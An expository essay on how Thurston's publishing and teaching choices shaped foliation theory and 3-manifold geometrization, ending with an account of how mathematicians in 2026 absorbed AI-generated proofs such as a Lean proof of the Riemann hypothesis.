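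The third row shows how Thurston's two causes could have worked together. With these numbers, a student will put up with hard proofs or a fast competitor for credit, but not both. With other numbers, either cause could be enough to deter the student.

The specialist stays because she has already put in the effort to learn the field. In the model, a field therefore loses its new students before its experts, which fits Thurston's memory that graduate students stopped studying foliations. For the experts to leave too, the value of the alternative must rise, in the example from 2 to more than 5. Thurston's theory of surfaces may have made the alternative attractive enough to draw experts away at Orsay.

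Even a very fast competitor can't work on everything. Suppose he will attack a fraction $f$ of the problems a student might choose, and the student can't tell which. The student's chance of being first is then $0.1f+0.5(1-f)$. Entering is worthwhile if this is above 0.3, so $f$ must be below one half. Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained, so the true $f$ may have been fairly low. But students had to rely on their own estimates of $f$, and an adviser who told them that Thurston was cleaning out the field would have raised those estimates.

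### The need for an audience

The model treats $C$ and $U$ as fixed, but both depend on other people. When mathematicians describe how they choose problems, they usually talk about a problem's beauty and worth. Ashton (2018), in *Mathematical problem choice and the contact of minds*, argues that they also need some assurance of an audience. She takes the phrase "contact of minds" from Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who studied persuasion and thought their theory did not apply to mathematics. Ashton disagrees, because choosing a problem also means choosing what to argue about.

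In their survey *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, Aberdein and Ashton (2023) set out four conditions for contact of minds. Speakers must care what their listeners think and be open to challenge, listeners must be prepared to change their minds, and both sides must share a language. Aberdein and Ashton use Thurston's experience with foliations to illustrate how research can falter without an engaged community. The conditions fit the case. Thurston's papers assumed a background that few readers had, so the shared language was limited, and as people left, there were fewer who might be willing to listen. But Aberdein and Ashton take the story from Thurston's essay, so their survey is not independent evidence that this is why people left. Hanna and Larvor warn about this kind of reliance on one famous mathematician.

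For *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems* (2015), Misfeldt and Johansen interviewed thirteen tenured pure mathematicians, all men. They rarely gave interest as their main reason for choosing a problem without also giving other reasons. One named three criteria, which correspond quite closely to $U$, $C$ and $p$. The problem should interest him, it should interest other mathematicians, and he should have some expectation of getting results. Another said his group had chosen a popular topic because they had an approach that gave them a head start, but he avoided one part of the work because "some people simply have an extra gear". Competing with Thurston must have felt similar.

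Almost all of the mathematicians interviewed said that their new problems often grew out of their earlier work. One would expect this if learning a subject takes a lot of work, and it makes it plausible that specialists would stay in a field after students stopped arriving. Funding and what management wanted mattered to very few. What other mathematicians found interesting was the only outside influence that came up in every interview.

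If the audience matters this much, departures can continue even if the competitor does nothing more. The specialist in the model stays as long as $1+U$ is greater than 2. If enough colleagues leave that $U$ falls from 4 to less than 1, she leaves too, even if nobody else has worked on her problems. She would leave sooner if the credit for solving them also shrank because fewer people cared.

### Is enjoyment enough?

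One might object that people who enjoy a subject will stay in it even if one person dominates the field. Thurston wrote about the joy of discovering new mathematics, rediscovering old mathematics, learning a way of thinking from someone else, and finding a new way to explain something. A faster competitor interferes only with the first. Some people did keep working on foliations, in Lille and elsewhere, which is consistent with the model if they valued understanding highly enough.

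The interviews suggest that enjoyment often isn't enough. One mathematician interviewed by Misfeldt and Johansen put a line of research on hold after he and his collaborator had trouble publishing a result from it, even though they found the work very interesting. Another spent a lot of time on something before discovering that nobody else was interested, "and that was not much fun". Misfeldt and Johansen could not tell whether such people mainly wanted publications or company. These men had permanent jobs, and a student without one would presumably find it even harder to continue for enjoyment alone. But there were only thirteen interviews, and none of the reported cases is about a field that one person dominated.

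The debate over Jaffe and Quinn's article includes better cases for the objection. Daniel Gorenstein led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, in a proof that takes up an estimated 15,000 journal pages. Jaffe and Quinn describe him as handing out parts of the problem to an informal team, although Saunders Mac Lane replied that they had overrated the organising and underrated the ideas of others. René Thom was the leading figure in the theory of singularities. The topologist Christopher Zeeman recalled that Thom turned the key unsolved steps into conjectures and encouraged others to prove them. Bernard Malgrange, who proved one of the most important, wrote that he had been sceptical about it and that Thom had needed to make a great effort to persuade him.

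People stayed in these fields, and no doubt many of them enjoyed the work. But Gorenstein and Thom also left them theorems to prove, so we can't tell from these cases whether enjoyment would have been enough without the credit. The cases do show that one person can set the direction of a field without emptying it. Thurston did the same in part of foliation theory, where he left conjectures about taut foliations for Gabai to work on.

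## Geometrization: ideas taught first, proofs published slowly

In his essay, Thurston contrasted foliations with his later work on three-dimensional manifolds. In both subjects he had theorems that nobody else could prove, but with manifolds he put most of his effort into teaching the ideas behind them and published the proofs slowly. He left the central conjecture open because he could not prove it. Mathematicians entered the subject, whereas they had left foliations, and it stayed active for more than thirty years.

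### From surfaces to 3-manifolds

Topologists traditionally stretch and bend spaces freely, while geometers study exact distances. *The Hyperbolic Revolution* (Bonahon, 2023) describes how the two fields converged in the late 1970s and early 1980s, following Thurston's work. Mathematicians had known since Poincaré's time that the fields were closely connected for surfaces, and Thurston started from that connection in *Three Dimensional Manifolds, Kleinian Groups and Hyperbolic Geometry* (1982).

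Every closed orientable surface has a geometry of constant curvature $K$, in which it looks the same near every point. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem shows which geometry a surface has:

$$K\cdot\text{area}=2\pi\chi .$$

Area is positive, so $K$ has the same sign as the Euler characteristic $\chi$. The sphere has $\chi=2$ and spherical geometry. The torus has $\chi=0$ and flat geometry. Every surface with two or more holes has negative $\chi$ and hyperbolic geometry.

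One can build the surface with two holes by gluing the sides of an octagon in pairs so that all eight corners meet at one point. The angles at that point must add up to 360 degrees, so each corner of a regular octagon must measure 45 degrees. A flat regular octagon has corners of 135 degrees, so it doesn't fit. In the hyperbolic plane, a regular octagon's corners become sharper as it grows, and at one size they measure exactly 45 degrees.

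The same method works with solids in dimension three. *Geometrisation of 3-manifolds* (Martelli, 2026) describes two manifolds made from a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve pentagonal faces. If we glue each face to the opposite one after a tenth of a turn, the edges meet in threes, so neighbouring faces must meet at 120 degrees. In flat space the angle is about 117 degrees. In spherical geometry the angles widen as the solid grows, so a dodecahedron of the right size has the required angle and the manifold is spherical. If we use three tenths of a turn instead, the edges meet in fives and the angle must be 72 degrees, which requires a hyperbolic dodecahedron.

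Herbert Seifert and Constantin Weber found the hyperbolic example in 1933. Only two hyperbolic 3-manifolds were known before it, and according to Martelli, the next ones appeared about forty years later.

Thurston showed that 3-manifolds need eight geometries. A manifold has one of these geometries if any two of its points have neighbourhoods with exactly the same distances. But in five of the eight, the curvature depends on the direction.

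| Geometry | A manifold that has it |
|---|---|
| Spherical | A dodecahedron glued with a tenth of a turn |
| Flat | A cube with opposite faces glued straight across |
| Hyperbolic | A dodecahedron glued with three tenths of a turn |
| $S^2\times\mathbb{R}$ | The product of a sphere and a circle |
| $\mathbb{H}^2\times\mathbb{R}$ | The product of a two-holed surface and a circle |
| $\widetilde{SL}_2$ | The unit tangent vectors on a two-holed surface |
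| Nil | A torus bundle with matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Sol | A torus bundle with matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ |

The unit tangent vectors also carry Roussarie's foliation, the first with a non-zero Godbillon–Vey number. A torus bundle is a stack of tori with the top one glued to the bottom one using the matrix. The Nil matrix shears the torus, and the Sol matrix stretches it about 2.6 times in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in another. The tori must therefore change shape gradually up the stack so that the top one matches the bottom one.

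### The conjecture

Many 3-manifolds have none of the eight geometries. In his geometrization conjecture, Thurston proposed that one can cut every closed 3-manifold in a standard way into pieces that each have one.

The first cuts are along spheres, and a ball fills each hole that a cut leaves. Hellmuth Kneser proved in 1929 that this process ends, and John Milnor proved in 1962 that it always gives the same "prime" pieces. The remaining cuts are along incompressible tori. A surface other than a sphere is incompressible if every loop on it that shrinks to a point in the manifold also shrinks to a point on the surface. To make these cuts standard too, one uses only tori that every other incompressible torus can slide clear of. William Jaco and Peter Shalen published this theory in 1979, as did Klaus Johannson, who worked independently.

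The Poincaré conjecture, which dates from 1904, is a special case. It says that a closed 3-manifold $M$ is the 3-sphere if every loop in it shrinks to a point. Martelli derives it from geometrization roughly as follows:

1. Cut $M$ into prime pieces. Loops in each piece still shrink, and joining 3-spheres gives another 3-sphere, so it is enough to show that each piece is a 3-sphere.
2. A torus has loops that don't shrink on it. In these pieces every loop shrinks, so they contain no incompressible torus and need no further cuts.
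3. By geometrization, each piece has one of the eight geometries. It is therefore a quotient $X/\Gamma$, where $X$ is one of eight model spaces and $\Gamma$ is a copy of the piece's fundamental group. Since every loop shrinks, $\Gamma$ is trivial and the piece is $X$ itself.
4. Seven of the model spaces extend to infinity. The only closed one is the 3-sphere.

At a symposium on Poincaré in 1980, Thurston said that his geometrization conjecture put Poincaré's into "a fuller and more constructive context". It had the advantage that people could test it, because it makes a prediction about every 3-manifold, while the Poincaré conjecture concerns only the 3-sphere and manifolds that might be mistaken for it. By 1994 Thurston could point to a great deal of computer evidence for geometrization.

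### What Thurston proved

A prime 3-manifold is called Haken, after Wolfgang Haken, if it contains an incompressible surface. Thurston proved the geometrization conjecture for all Haken manifolds. The hardest part was showing that a closed Haken manifold with no incompressible torus is hyperbolic. The theorem could not settle the Poincaré conjecture, because a manifold in which every loop can be shrunk to a point contains no incompressible surface.

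Haken had shown how to cut such a manifold repeatedly along surfaces until only balls are left. Thurston started with the balls and gave each larger piece a hyperbolic geometry as he glued the manifold back together.

The difficulty is to make the geometry match where the pieces meet. Suppose that cutting $M$ along a surface leaves a piece $N$ that already has a hyperbolic geometry. In fact $N$ has a whole family of them, one for each possible shape $X$ of its boundary. The space of all these shapes is called Teichmüller space. The geometry of $N$ also determines another shape, $\sigma(X)$, which is roughly how the boundary looks from inside $N$. When we glue the boundary surfaces together, the outer shape of each must match the inner shape of its partner. If $\tau$ is the map that carries shapes from each surface to its partner, the condition is

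$$\tau(\sigma(X))=X .$$

So the problem is to find a fixed point, a shape that $\tau\sigma$ leaves unchanged. In the main case, Thurston proved that $\sigma$ sends all of Teichmüller space, which is unbounded, into a bounded region. If one then starts with any shape and applies $\tau\sigma$ repeatedly, the shapes converge to a fixed point. A theorem by Bernard Maskit guarantees that the glued manifold is hyperbolic.

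This argument fails if $N$ is only a thickened surface, $S\times[0,1]$. Then $\sigma$ just exchanges the shapes at the two ends, so nothing shrinks. In this case $M$ is a surface bundle, made like the torus bundles by gluing the top of a stack of surfaces to the bottom with a map $\varphi$. Thurston's theory of surfaces shows that, if $S$ has at least two holes, $\varphi$ can be deformed into one of three types, and Martelli describes how the type determines the geometry:

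- If some power of $\varphi$ is the identity, $M$ has the geometry $\mathbb{H}^2\times\mathbb{R}$.
- If $\varphi$ preserves a collection of loops that don't shrink on $S$, then $M$ contains an incompressible torus.
- If $\varphi$ is pseudo-Anosov, meaning that it stretches $S$ along the leaves of one foliation and shrinks it along the leaves of another, $M$ is hyperbolic.

To prove the pseudo-Anosov case, Thurston took a sequence of hyperbolic thickened surfaces and used $\varphi$ to push the shapes at their two ends farther and farther apart. His double limit theorem shows that the geometries still converge.

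Dennis Sullivan's recollections, in Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, give a rough timetable. In late 1976 Thurston told him that these bundles were hyperbolic, but said he couldn't explain why because Sullivan didn't know enough differential geometry. A few weeks later Thurston essentially understood the proof for the other Haken manifolds. The bundles took him about two more years. When they met in the Alps in 1978, Thurston had a complete but very complicated argument, and Sullivan had a rigidity theorem that simplified it.

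### Teaching the subject

Thurston recalled that no group of mathematicians had been working toward either the conjecture or his theorem. Most topologists considered hyperbolic geometry an obscure side branch, and a distinguished colleague of Valentin Poénaru's called it "a gadget". Thurston counted ten different theories that the proof drew on. As he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community".

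Thurston wrote notes for his graduate course at Princeton, and the university distributed them in 1980 as *The Geometry and Topology of Three-Manifolds* (Thurston 1980). He had sent early instalments to a few people, then others asked for copies, and eventually he was mailing new notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months. At Orsay, the topologists photocopied each chapter and left bound copies in the secretaries' office, where visitors from all over France had to go to sign papers.

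Thurston tried to put his real thoughts into the notes. Readers told him the notes were beautiful and inspiring, but that their seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of a single section and would have liked more explanation. Few people worked through the harder parts until much later, but a seminar that filled in the details also got practice with the ideas.

Thurston relied less on words in class. Sullivan remembers him silently rolling a paper model on the lecturer's table for several minutes, until the students could feel that its curved surface was intrinsically flat.

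In the summer of 1980, Thurston presented the Haken proof at a workshop at Bowdoin College in Maine. There, topologists and analysts each needed an hour for steps that the other group grasped in two minutes. Many other steps should have taken anyone two minutes, he wrote, but nobody there could have understood them in less than an hour. Knowing the audience better would not have helped with these steps, because no existing group had the necessary concepts.

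Other people gradually learned to explain the proof. At IHÉS in 1977, William Abikoff outlined the part about manifolds that are not bundles in a four-hour session, two years before the details began to appear in the notes. In 1981, on a flight to California, Sullivan decided to lecture there on the whole theorem, twice a day for four or five days. He woke at about midnight each night, identified what he did not understand, and telephoned Thurston in Princeton at four in the morning, Californian time. By eight he had two lectures ready. Sullivan was one of the strongest topologists in the world and had already spent a year running seminars on the proof with Thurston, but he still needed Thurston's help every day.

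Thurston wrote that he concentrated on shared concepts partly because of what had happened with foliations and partly because of "social pressures". He explained the details to the few people who were ready for them. He also wrote some papers containing the main parts of the proof, but they drew almost no response. One appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1986, and he put two sequels online in 1998 but never published them in a journal. Sullivan confirms that Thurston delayed writing a definitive text because he did not want to repeat the effect his foliation papers had on that field. Sullivan wrote this after Thurston's death, long after the essay appeared, but he had worked closely with Thurston in those years.

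### What other mathematicians did

The Orsay seminar on Thurston's theory of surfaces published its book in 1979. The book included an introduction to hyperbolic geometry, which very few reference books covered at the time, and many young topologists learned the subject from it. About thirty years later, there was still enough demand for an English translation.

Mathematicians began using the Haken theorem before a full proof was published. In July 1979, Michel Boileau heard Thurston lecture on a newly completed proof of the Smith conjecture that depended on the theorem. The conjecture says that if a rotation-like symmetry of the 3-sphere leaves a circle of points fixed, the circle cannot be knotted.

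Others wrote their own versions of the Haken proof. John Morgan published a long outline in 1984, in a book about the Smith conjecture. Around 1990 Curtis McMullen found a new proof of the fixed-point step by estimating how strongly the map contracts distances in Teichmüller space. In 1996 Jean-Pierre Otal published a book on surface bundles that replaced part of Thurston's argument with one about groups acting on infinitely branching trees. Michael Kapovich published a book-length account of the theorem in 2001. McMullen and Otal added ideas of their own, which supports Thurston's claim that new proofs of the theorem led to further mathematics.

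Thurston ended his 1982 article with 24 questions about 3-manifolds and Kleinian groups, which are discrete groups of symmetries of hyperbolic space. Ohshika and Papadopoulos describe the list as the driving force of research in both subjects for more than thirty years. In a lecture in Trieste, Series (2005) reported that mathematicians had proved three of the main conjectures about Kleinian groups within the previous five years. Only five of the 24 questions were still unanswered in early 2012, according to the survey *3-manifold groups* (2012).

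The first question, the geometrization conjecture itself, was the most famous, and Thurston tried hard to prove it. One of his methods was to remove a knot from the manifold, give what remained a hyperbolic geometry, and put the knot back as a crease. He then tried to open the angle around the crease from zero to 360 degrees, at which point the crease would disappear. This led him to a geometrization theorem for orbifolds, but not to a proof of the full conjecture.

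Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in three papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. He used the Ricci flow, an equation Richard Hamilton had introduced, which changes the distances in a manifold according to its curvature, somewhat as heat flow evens out temperature. Thurston had used one of Hamilton's theorems in a special case of his orbifold argument, but in 1994 he predicted that the general proof would probably not extend his own. In Paris in 2010 he said he could not have found Perelman's proof, because "some of Perelman's strengths are my weaknesses".

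In 2012 Ian Agol settled four of the five remaining questions, all four closely related. Building on work by Daniel Wise, and by Jeremy Kahn and Vladimir Markovic, he showed that every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has a finite covering that is a surface bundle, the kind of manifold that had taken Thurston two extra years. The last question is whether the volumes of hyperbolic 3-manifolds are all rational multiples of one another. Thurston conjectured that they are not.

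Perelman's proof is weak evidence for Thurston's way of teaching. It came from geometric analysis, a field with its own specialists, and hardly used the concepts in the Princeton notes. Thurston's main contribution to it was the conjecture itself. Agol's work is better evidence, because it answered questions Thurston had asked and used ideas Thurston's readers had been developing for thirty years.

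### Was the unpublished proof a roadblock?

Jaffe and Quinn included the Haken theorem among their "cautionary tales" in 1993. They called it a grand insight with beautiful but insufficient hints, and complained that Thurston had never fully published the proof. The claim, they wrote, had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many investigators. They thought such claims leave a "dead area" where nobody can earn credit for supplying the details.

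Thurston replied that he had a clear and complete proof, which he had checked carefully and which had survived scrutiny by others. Mathematicians had quickly accepted it and relied on it because of the existing documents, their experience of his earlier work and the opinions of experts to whom he had explained the proof at length. By 1994, he wrote, he and others had published sources documenting the theorem, and nobody in the field had told him that they needed details they could not get.

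Jaffe and Quinn were right that Thurston's own publications were incomplete. His reply also made the documentation sound more complete than it was, since Otal's book on surface bundles did not appear until two years later. The people in the field were not the best people to ask, because anyone who had met a roadblock and gone elsewhere would have had no reason to write to Thurston about it.

But the dead area is hard to find. Jaffe and Quinn named no one the theorem had held up, and by 1993 it had led to the proof of the Smith conjecture, several theses and at least two published accounts by other people. McMullen and Otal received credit for reproving the theorem, though Jaffe and Quinn's theory makes such credit unlikely.

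Something similar happened with a theorem about rational functions that Thurston proved in 1982. He circulated several versions of a manuscript but never finished it. Adrien Douady and John Hubbard wrote out a proof from his outline, circulated it in 1984 and published it in 1993. The theorem became fundamental to a flourishing subject.

Thurston's geometrization theorem for orbifolds is a better example for Jaffe and Quinn's argument than the one they gave. For most of the thirteen years between his lectures on the theorem and Boileau's write-up, anyone outside Thurston's circle who wanted to use it had to trust him that it was true.

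### What it cost

Thurston wrote, "I have not published as much as I should." He listed several projects besides the Haken theorem that he had delivered badly or not at all. At a conference in Tokyo in 1998, he said what he had in mind was much more beautiful than what he could put on paper. The book he made from the Princeton notes, published in 1997, covers only the first few chapters, though in much more detail. The later chapters had still not appeared as a book by 2002, when the institute he had once directed put the original notes online.

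He also admitted that he had become somewhat disengaged as the subject developed and had done little to promote it or the careers of the people in it. He thought some of this was unavoidable, writing that one has to stop thinking very hard about a research direction in order to hand it over to students.

Other people bore some of these burdens. A student at Princeton could ask Thurston about a missing step, and Sullivan could telephone him, but a reader who knew neither man had to wait for Morgan's or Otal's account. Acceptance of the proof also depended on Thurston's reputation. An unknown mathematician with the same notes would probably not have found experts willing to spend years checking the argument.

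Thurston believed he had avoided the two worst outcomes. One was keeping his discoveries to himself, perhaps in the hope of proving the Poincaré conjecture. The other was presenting a perfect but hard-to-learn theory with nobody to keep it alive. He described his work on foliations in similar terms.

### Can the two episodes be compared?

It is tempting to treat the two episodes as an experiment in which Thurston published proofs in one field and taught ideas in the other. But much else was different as well:

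- **The central problem.** Thurston solved the existence problem for foliations. Geometrization remained open for more than twenty years after he proposed it, and it included the most famous problem in topology.
- **His reputation.** He began working on foliations as a graduate student. When he was posting his notes on 3-manifolds he was a Princeton professor with students of his own, and in 1982 he won the Fields Medal.
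- **The subject.** Foliations had attracted a crowd before he arrived. Few topologists knew hyperbolic geometry, so he had to teach it if anyone was to understand his theorems.
- **The date.** 3-manifolds came second and drew some of their researchers away from foliations, as at Orsay.

Thurston's other work helps to separate these factors a little:

| Subject | Was a central question still open? | How he presented his work | What happened next |
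|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of foliations | No | Published proofs | Many people left |
| Taut foliations | Yes | Published theorems and conjectures | Gabai and others developed it |
| Contact geometry | Yes, in higher dimensions | A published proof of less than a page | It remained active |
| 3-manifolds | Yes | Notes, courses and slow publication | It grew for decades |

In these four cases, a field's activity depended more clearly on whether its central question was still open than on how Thurston presented his work. Four cases involving one man cannot settle the matter, but they make it hard to credit the growth of 3-manifold theory entirely to his teaching. If he had proved the whole geometrization conjecture in 1980, many people might have left that field too, however good his notes were.

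Teaching ideas and delaying proofs are also separate choices. Thurston could in principle have sent out the same notes while publishing complete proofs. Morgan's outline would then have been less useful, but McMullen and Otal would still have had new arguments to publish. The case for the delay is therefore weaker than the case for teaching. The delay was also only partly deliberate. Thurston complained that the academic system had buried him in other work, which he tended to accept.

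A proof by Kahn and Markovic gives more direct evidence that the teaching mattered. They showed that every closed hyperbolic 3-manifold contains an incompressible surface, if the surface is allowed to pass through itself. They built such surfaces by gluing together a huge number of small pieces, each shifted by a fixed amount relative to its neighbours. As Sullivan followed the proof, he recognised devices that Thurston had introduced more than thirty years earlier and later taught to his students at Princeton, but the shift was new. When Kahn lectured on the proof in Banff, Thurston, sitting next to Sullivan, whispered that the shift was the step he himself had missed.

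## Have people absorbed what stronger systems found?

Readers who got stuck on one of Thurston's proofs could hope that Thurston, or someone he had talked to, would explain it. In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems by arguments that nobody fully understood when they came out. Computers had already checked the most famous of these proofs, so people knew those proofs were correct but had to find out how they worked. By early December mathematicians had absorbed some of these results but had barely begun to understand the proofs of others.

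### The Riemann hypothesis after two weeks

The Riemann zeta function is the sum $\zeta(s)=1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\cdots$ for numbers $s$ above 1, and extends naturally to every complex number except 1. Infinitely many of its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann thought it very probable that they all lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2.

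On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalized version for a family of related functions. The announcement was four pages long. The proof consisted of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No paper came with it. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

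Alpöge could not yet explain the whole proof. He had worked with Claude for months and had steered it towards the idea behind the final stage, but Claude went far beyond him near the end. He said he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and he promised to learn it and write it up properly. When Thurston proved his theorem about Haken manifolds, the infrastructure was at least in one person's head. Here it was scattered, presumably among specialists who knew different parts of it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

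Checking the code took about a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, had recently posted four questions to ask about such a proof. Does the theorem stated in Lean mean what mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that theorem? Could it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects each step? Torres reports that the Lean community's checks had covered all four by 21 November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran the proof through independently written kernels. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of them accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

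At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could at least read it, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Specialists soon had a clear account of one half of Alpöge and Claude's argument, the half that connects zeros to primes. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise, and let

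$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y,$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The sum counts the powers of primes up to $y$, giving less weight to the larger ones, and the other terms subtract the size one would expect. A classical formula expresses what is left, apart from a bounded error, as a sum of waves, one for each zero $\rho$ between the real parts 0 and 1:

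$$G(y)\approx-\sum_\rho\frac{y^\rho}{\rho(\rho-1)}.$$

A zero with real part $\beta$ gives a wave whose height grows like $y^\beta$. If every zero is on the critical line, all the waves grow like $\sqrt y$, and $G(y)$ stays below a fixed multiple of $\sqrt y$. A zero to the right of the line would add a wave that outgrows $\sqrt y$, and because waves rise as well as fall, $G$ would exceed that bound again and again. So an upper bound of roughly $\sqrt y$ rules out zeros to the right of the line. It also rules out zeros to the left, because a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero of real part $\beta$ with one of real part $1-\beta$.

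The proof uses slightly less than this. It bounds only certain positive combinations of such sums, and only on long intervals, from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$ for arbitrarily large $Y$. The extra work this requires is well understood, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki that divides the argument into fourteen components.

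The upper bound is the hard part to prove. Claude's proof gets it from a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. To handle primes up to $x$, the chain needs about $\sqrt x$ lifts, or about a thousand when $x$ is a million. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge expected it to astonish other mathematicians. Naskręcki's atlas links each step of the upper-bound proof to the relevant lines of Lean, but he had not checked every step individually.

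Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. Rubinstein proves the two estimates from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

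Olga Holtz's derivation is much shorter. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, she shows that it is enough to control an average of a sum over primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Twelve days after the announcement, two people had written accounts for human readers, but both left out the hard part, which is the arithmetic bound that the argument needs.

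Meanwhile, the Lean proof was getting shorter, as Alpöge had predicted. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein checked it the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Sernau also posted an edition for readers, about four times as long as the compact one. Even the compact edition would fill some 1,900 pages at forty lines a page, though a person could conceivably work through that.

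Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre at Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. For comparison, Robert Roussarie's Bourbaki report on Thurston's codimension-one theorem came within about a year of the paper. The attendance at Thorne's talk shows interest in the proof rather than understanding of it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expected on the day of the announcement that it would take years to distil the ideas. So far mathematicians have absorbed the framework of the proof, but Claude's contribution at its centre is still largely in code.

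### An earlier result that number theorists took over

Alpöge had already obtained a weaker theorem in August, working with Ralph Furman and Claude. They showed that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. The zeros they counted are also simple, which means that near each one the function behaves like $x$ near 0, not like $x^2$.

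Other mathematicians quickly took up this proof. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement by Knausgård from October, which raised the proportion to 67.35 per cent. In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) derived the theorem from older work by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined those methods 26 years before Claude.

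Number theorists had absorbed this result. Within about three months, several people had reproved it, improved it and connected it to work they already knew. Ye's proof suggests why it was easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's argument used mathematics that specialists had known for decades, so they could recognise the main steps once they knew the result was within reach.

The August theorem soon lost its importance. The Riemann hypothesis puts every zero on the critical line, and Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had proved in 2013 that, if it holds, at least 19/27 of the zeros (about 70 per cent) are simple, which is more than Knausgård had reached in October. People who had spent the autumn on the theorem kept the methods they had learned, but their numerical records were obsolete before the end of November.

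### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once. The next day Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by anyone. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked for many years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a solution even slightly better than a standard method gives is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP.

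Moshkovitz began reading that evening. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her text messages, which describe a paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known obstacles, and its central construction was an unfamiliar recursive code. She asked OpenAI's model Astra for the exact guarantees of one component, and it pieced them together from claims throughout the paper. She still thought there might be a more natural proof.

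These are one person's impressions after one evening, but few people were better prepared to read the paper. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) says that many AI proofs are too big for people to digest. Size was certainly an obstacle with the Riemann hypothesis, but Moshkovitz complained mostly about organisation and missing motivation, which also made Thurston's much shorter papers hard to read. At Orsay, David Epstein and Robert Edwards had explained Thurston's theorems to people who could not follow the papers, whereas Moshkovitz got her first explanations from an AI model.

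Another result in the October release was easier to adapt. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and so excluded a strip of fixed width for the first time. XinHang Ji set out to find a shorter, more readable proof of the same kind of theorem. In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026), Ji uses the Gaussian integers, numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. Their zeta function factors as

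$$\zeta_{\mathbb{Q}(i)}(s)=\zeta(s)\,L(s,\chi_{-4}).$$

The second factor is finite everywhere, so it cannot cancel a zero of $\zeta$. If the product has no zeros in a region, neither does $\zeta$. To control the product, Ji replaces the cubic Gauss sums in OpenAI's proof with quartic ones, which suit the Gaussian integers.

Ji's theorem excludes zeros with real part above 599/600. This strip is 75 times narrower than the one OpenAI excluded, so the result is much weaker. But it still proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and working out how to move the method from one number system to another is good evidence that Ji understood it.

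Cătălin Cârstea and Lauri Oksanen list many other follow-ups in a November paper, *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026). Baiying Liu slightly enlarged the region without zeros. Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner, with the company Axiom Math, proved a similar theorem for the zeta functions of other number systems. Peter Murphy used the original theorem to study class numbers, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in a number system. Outside number theory, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended OpenAI's bound on the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication from complex numbers to arbitrary fields, and Jacob Sussman improved a bound for the discrete Fourier transform.

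All of this happened within about two months, faster than anything in the history of Thurston's foliation theorems. But most of these follow-ups are in Lean, where a person can use a theorem without understanding its proof, much as a programmer can call a function without reading its code. To draw consequences from the quasi-Riemann theorem, Murphy needed its statement but not necessarily its proof. Liu's and Sussman's improvements required changing the proofs, so they are better evidence that somebody, or some AI system, had worked out which steps mattered.

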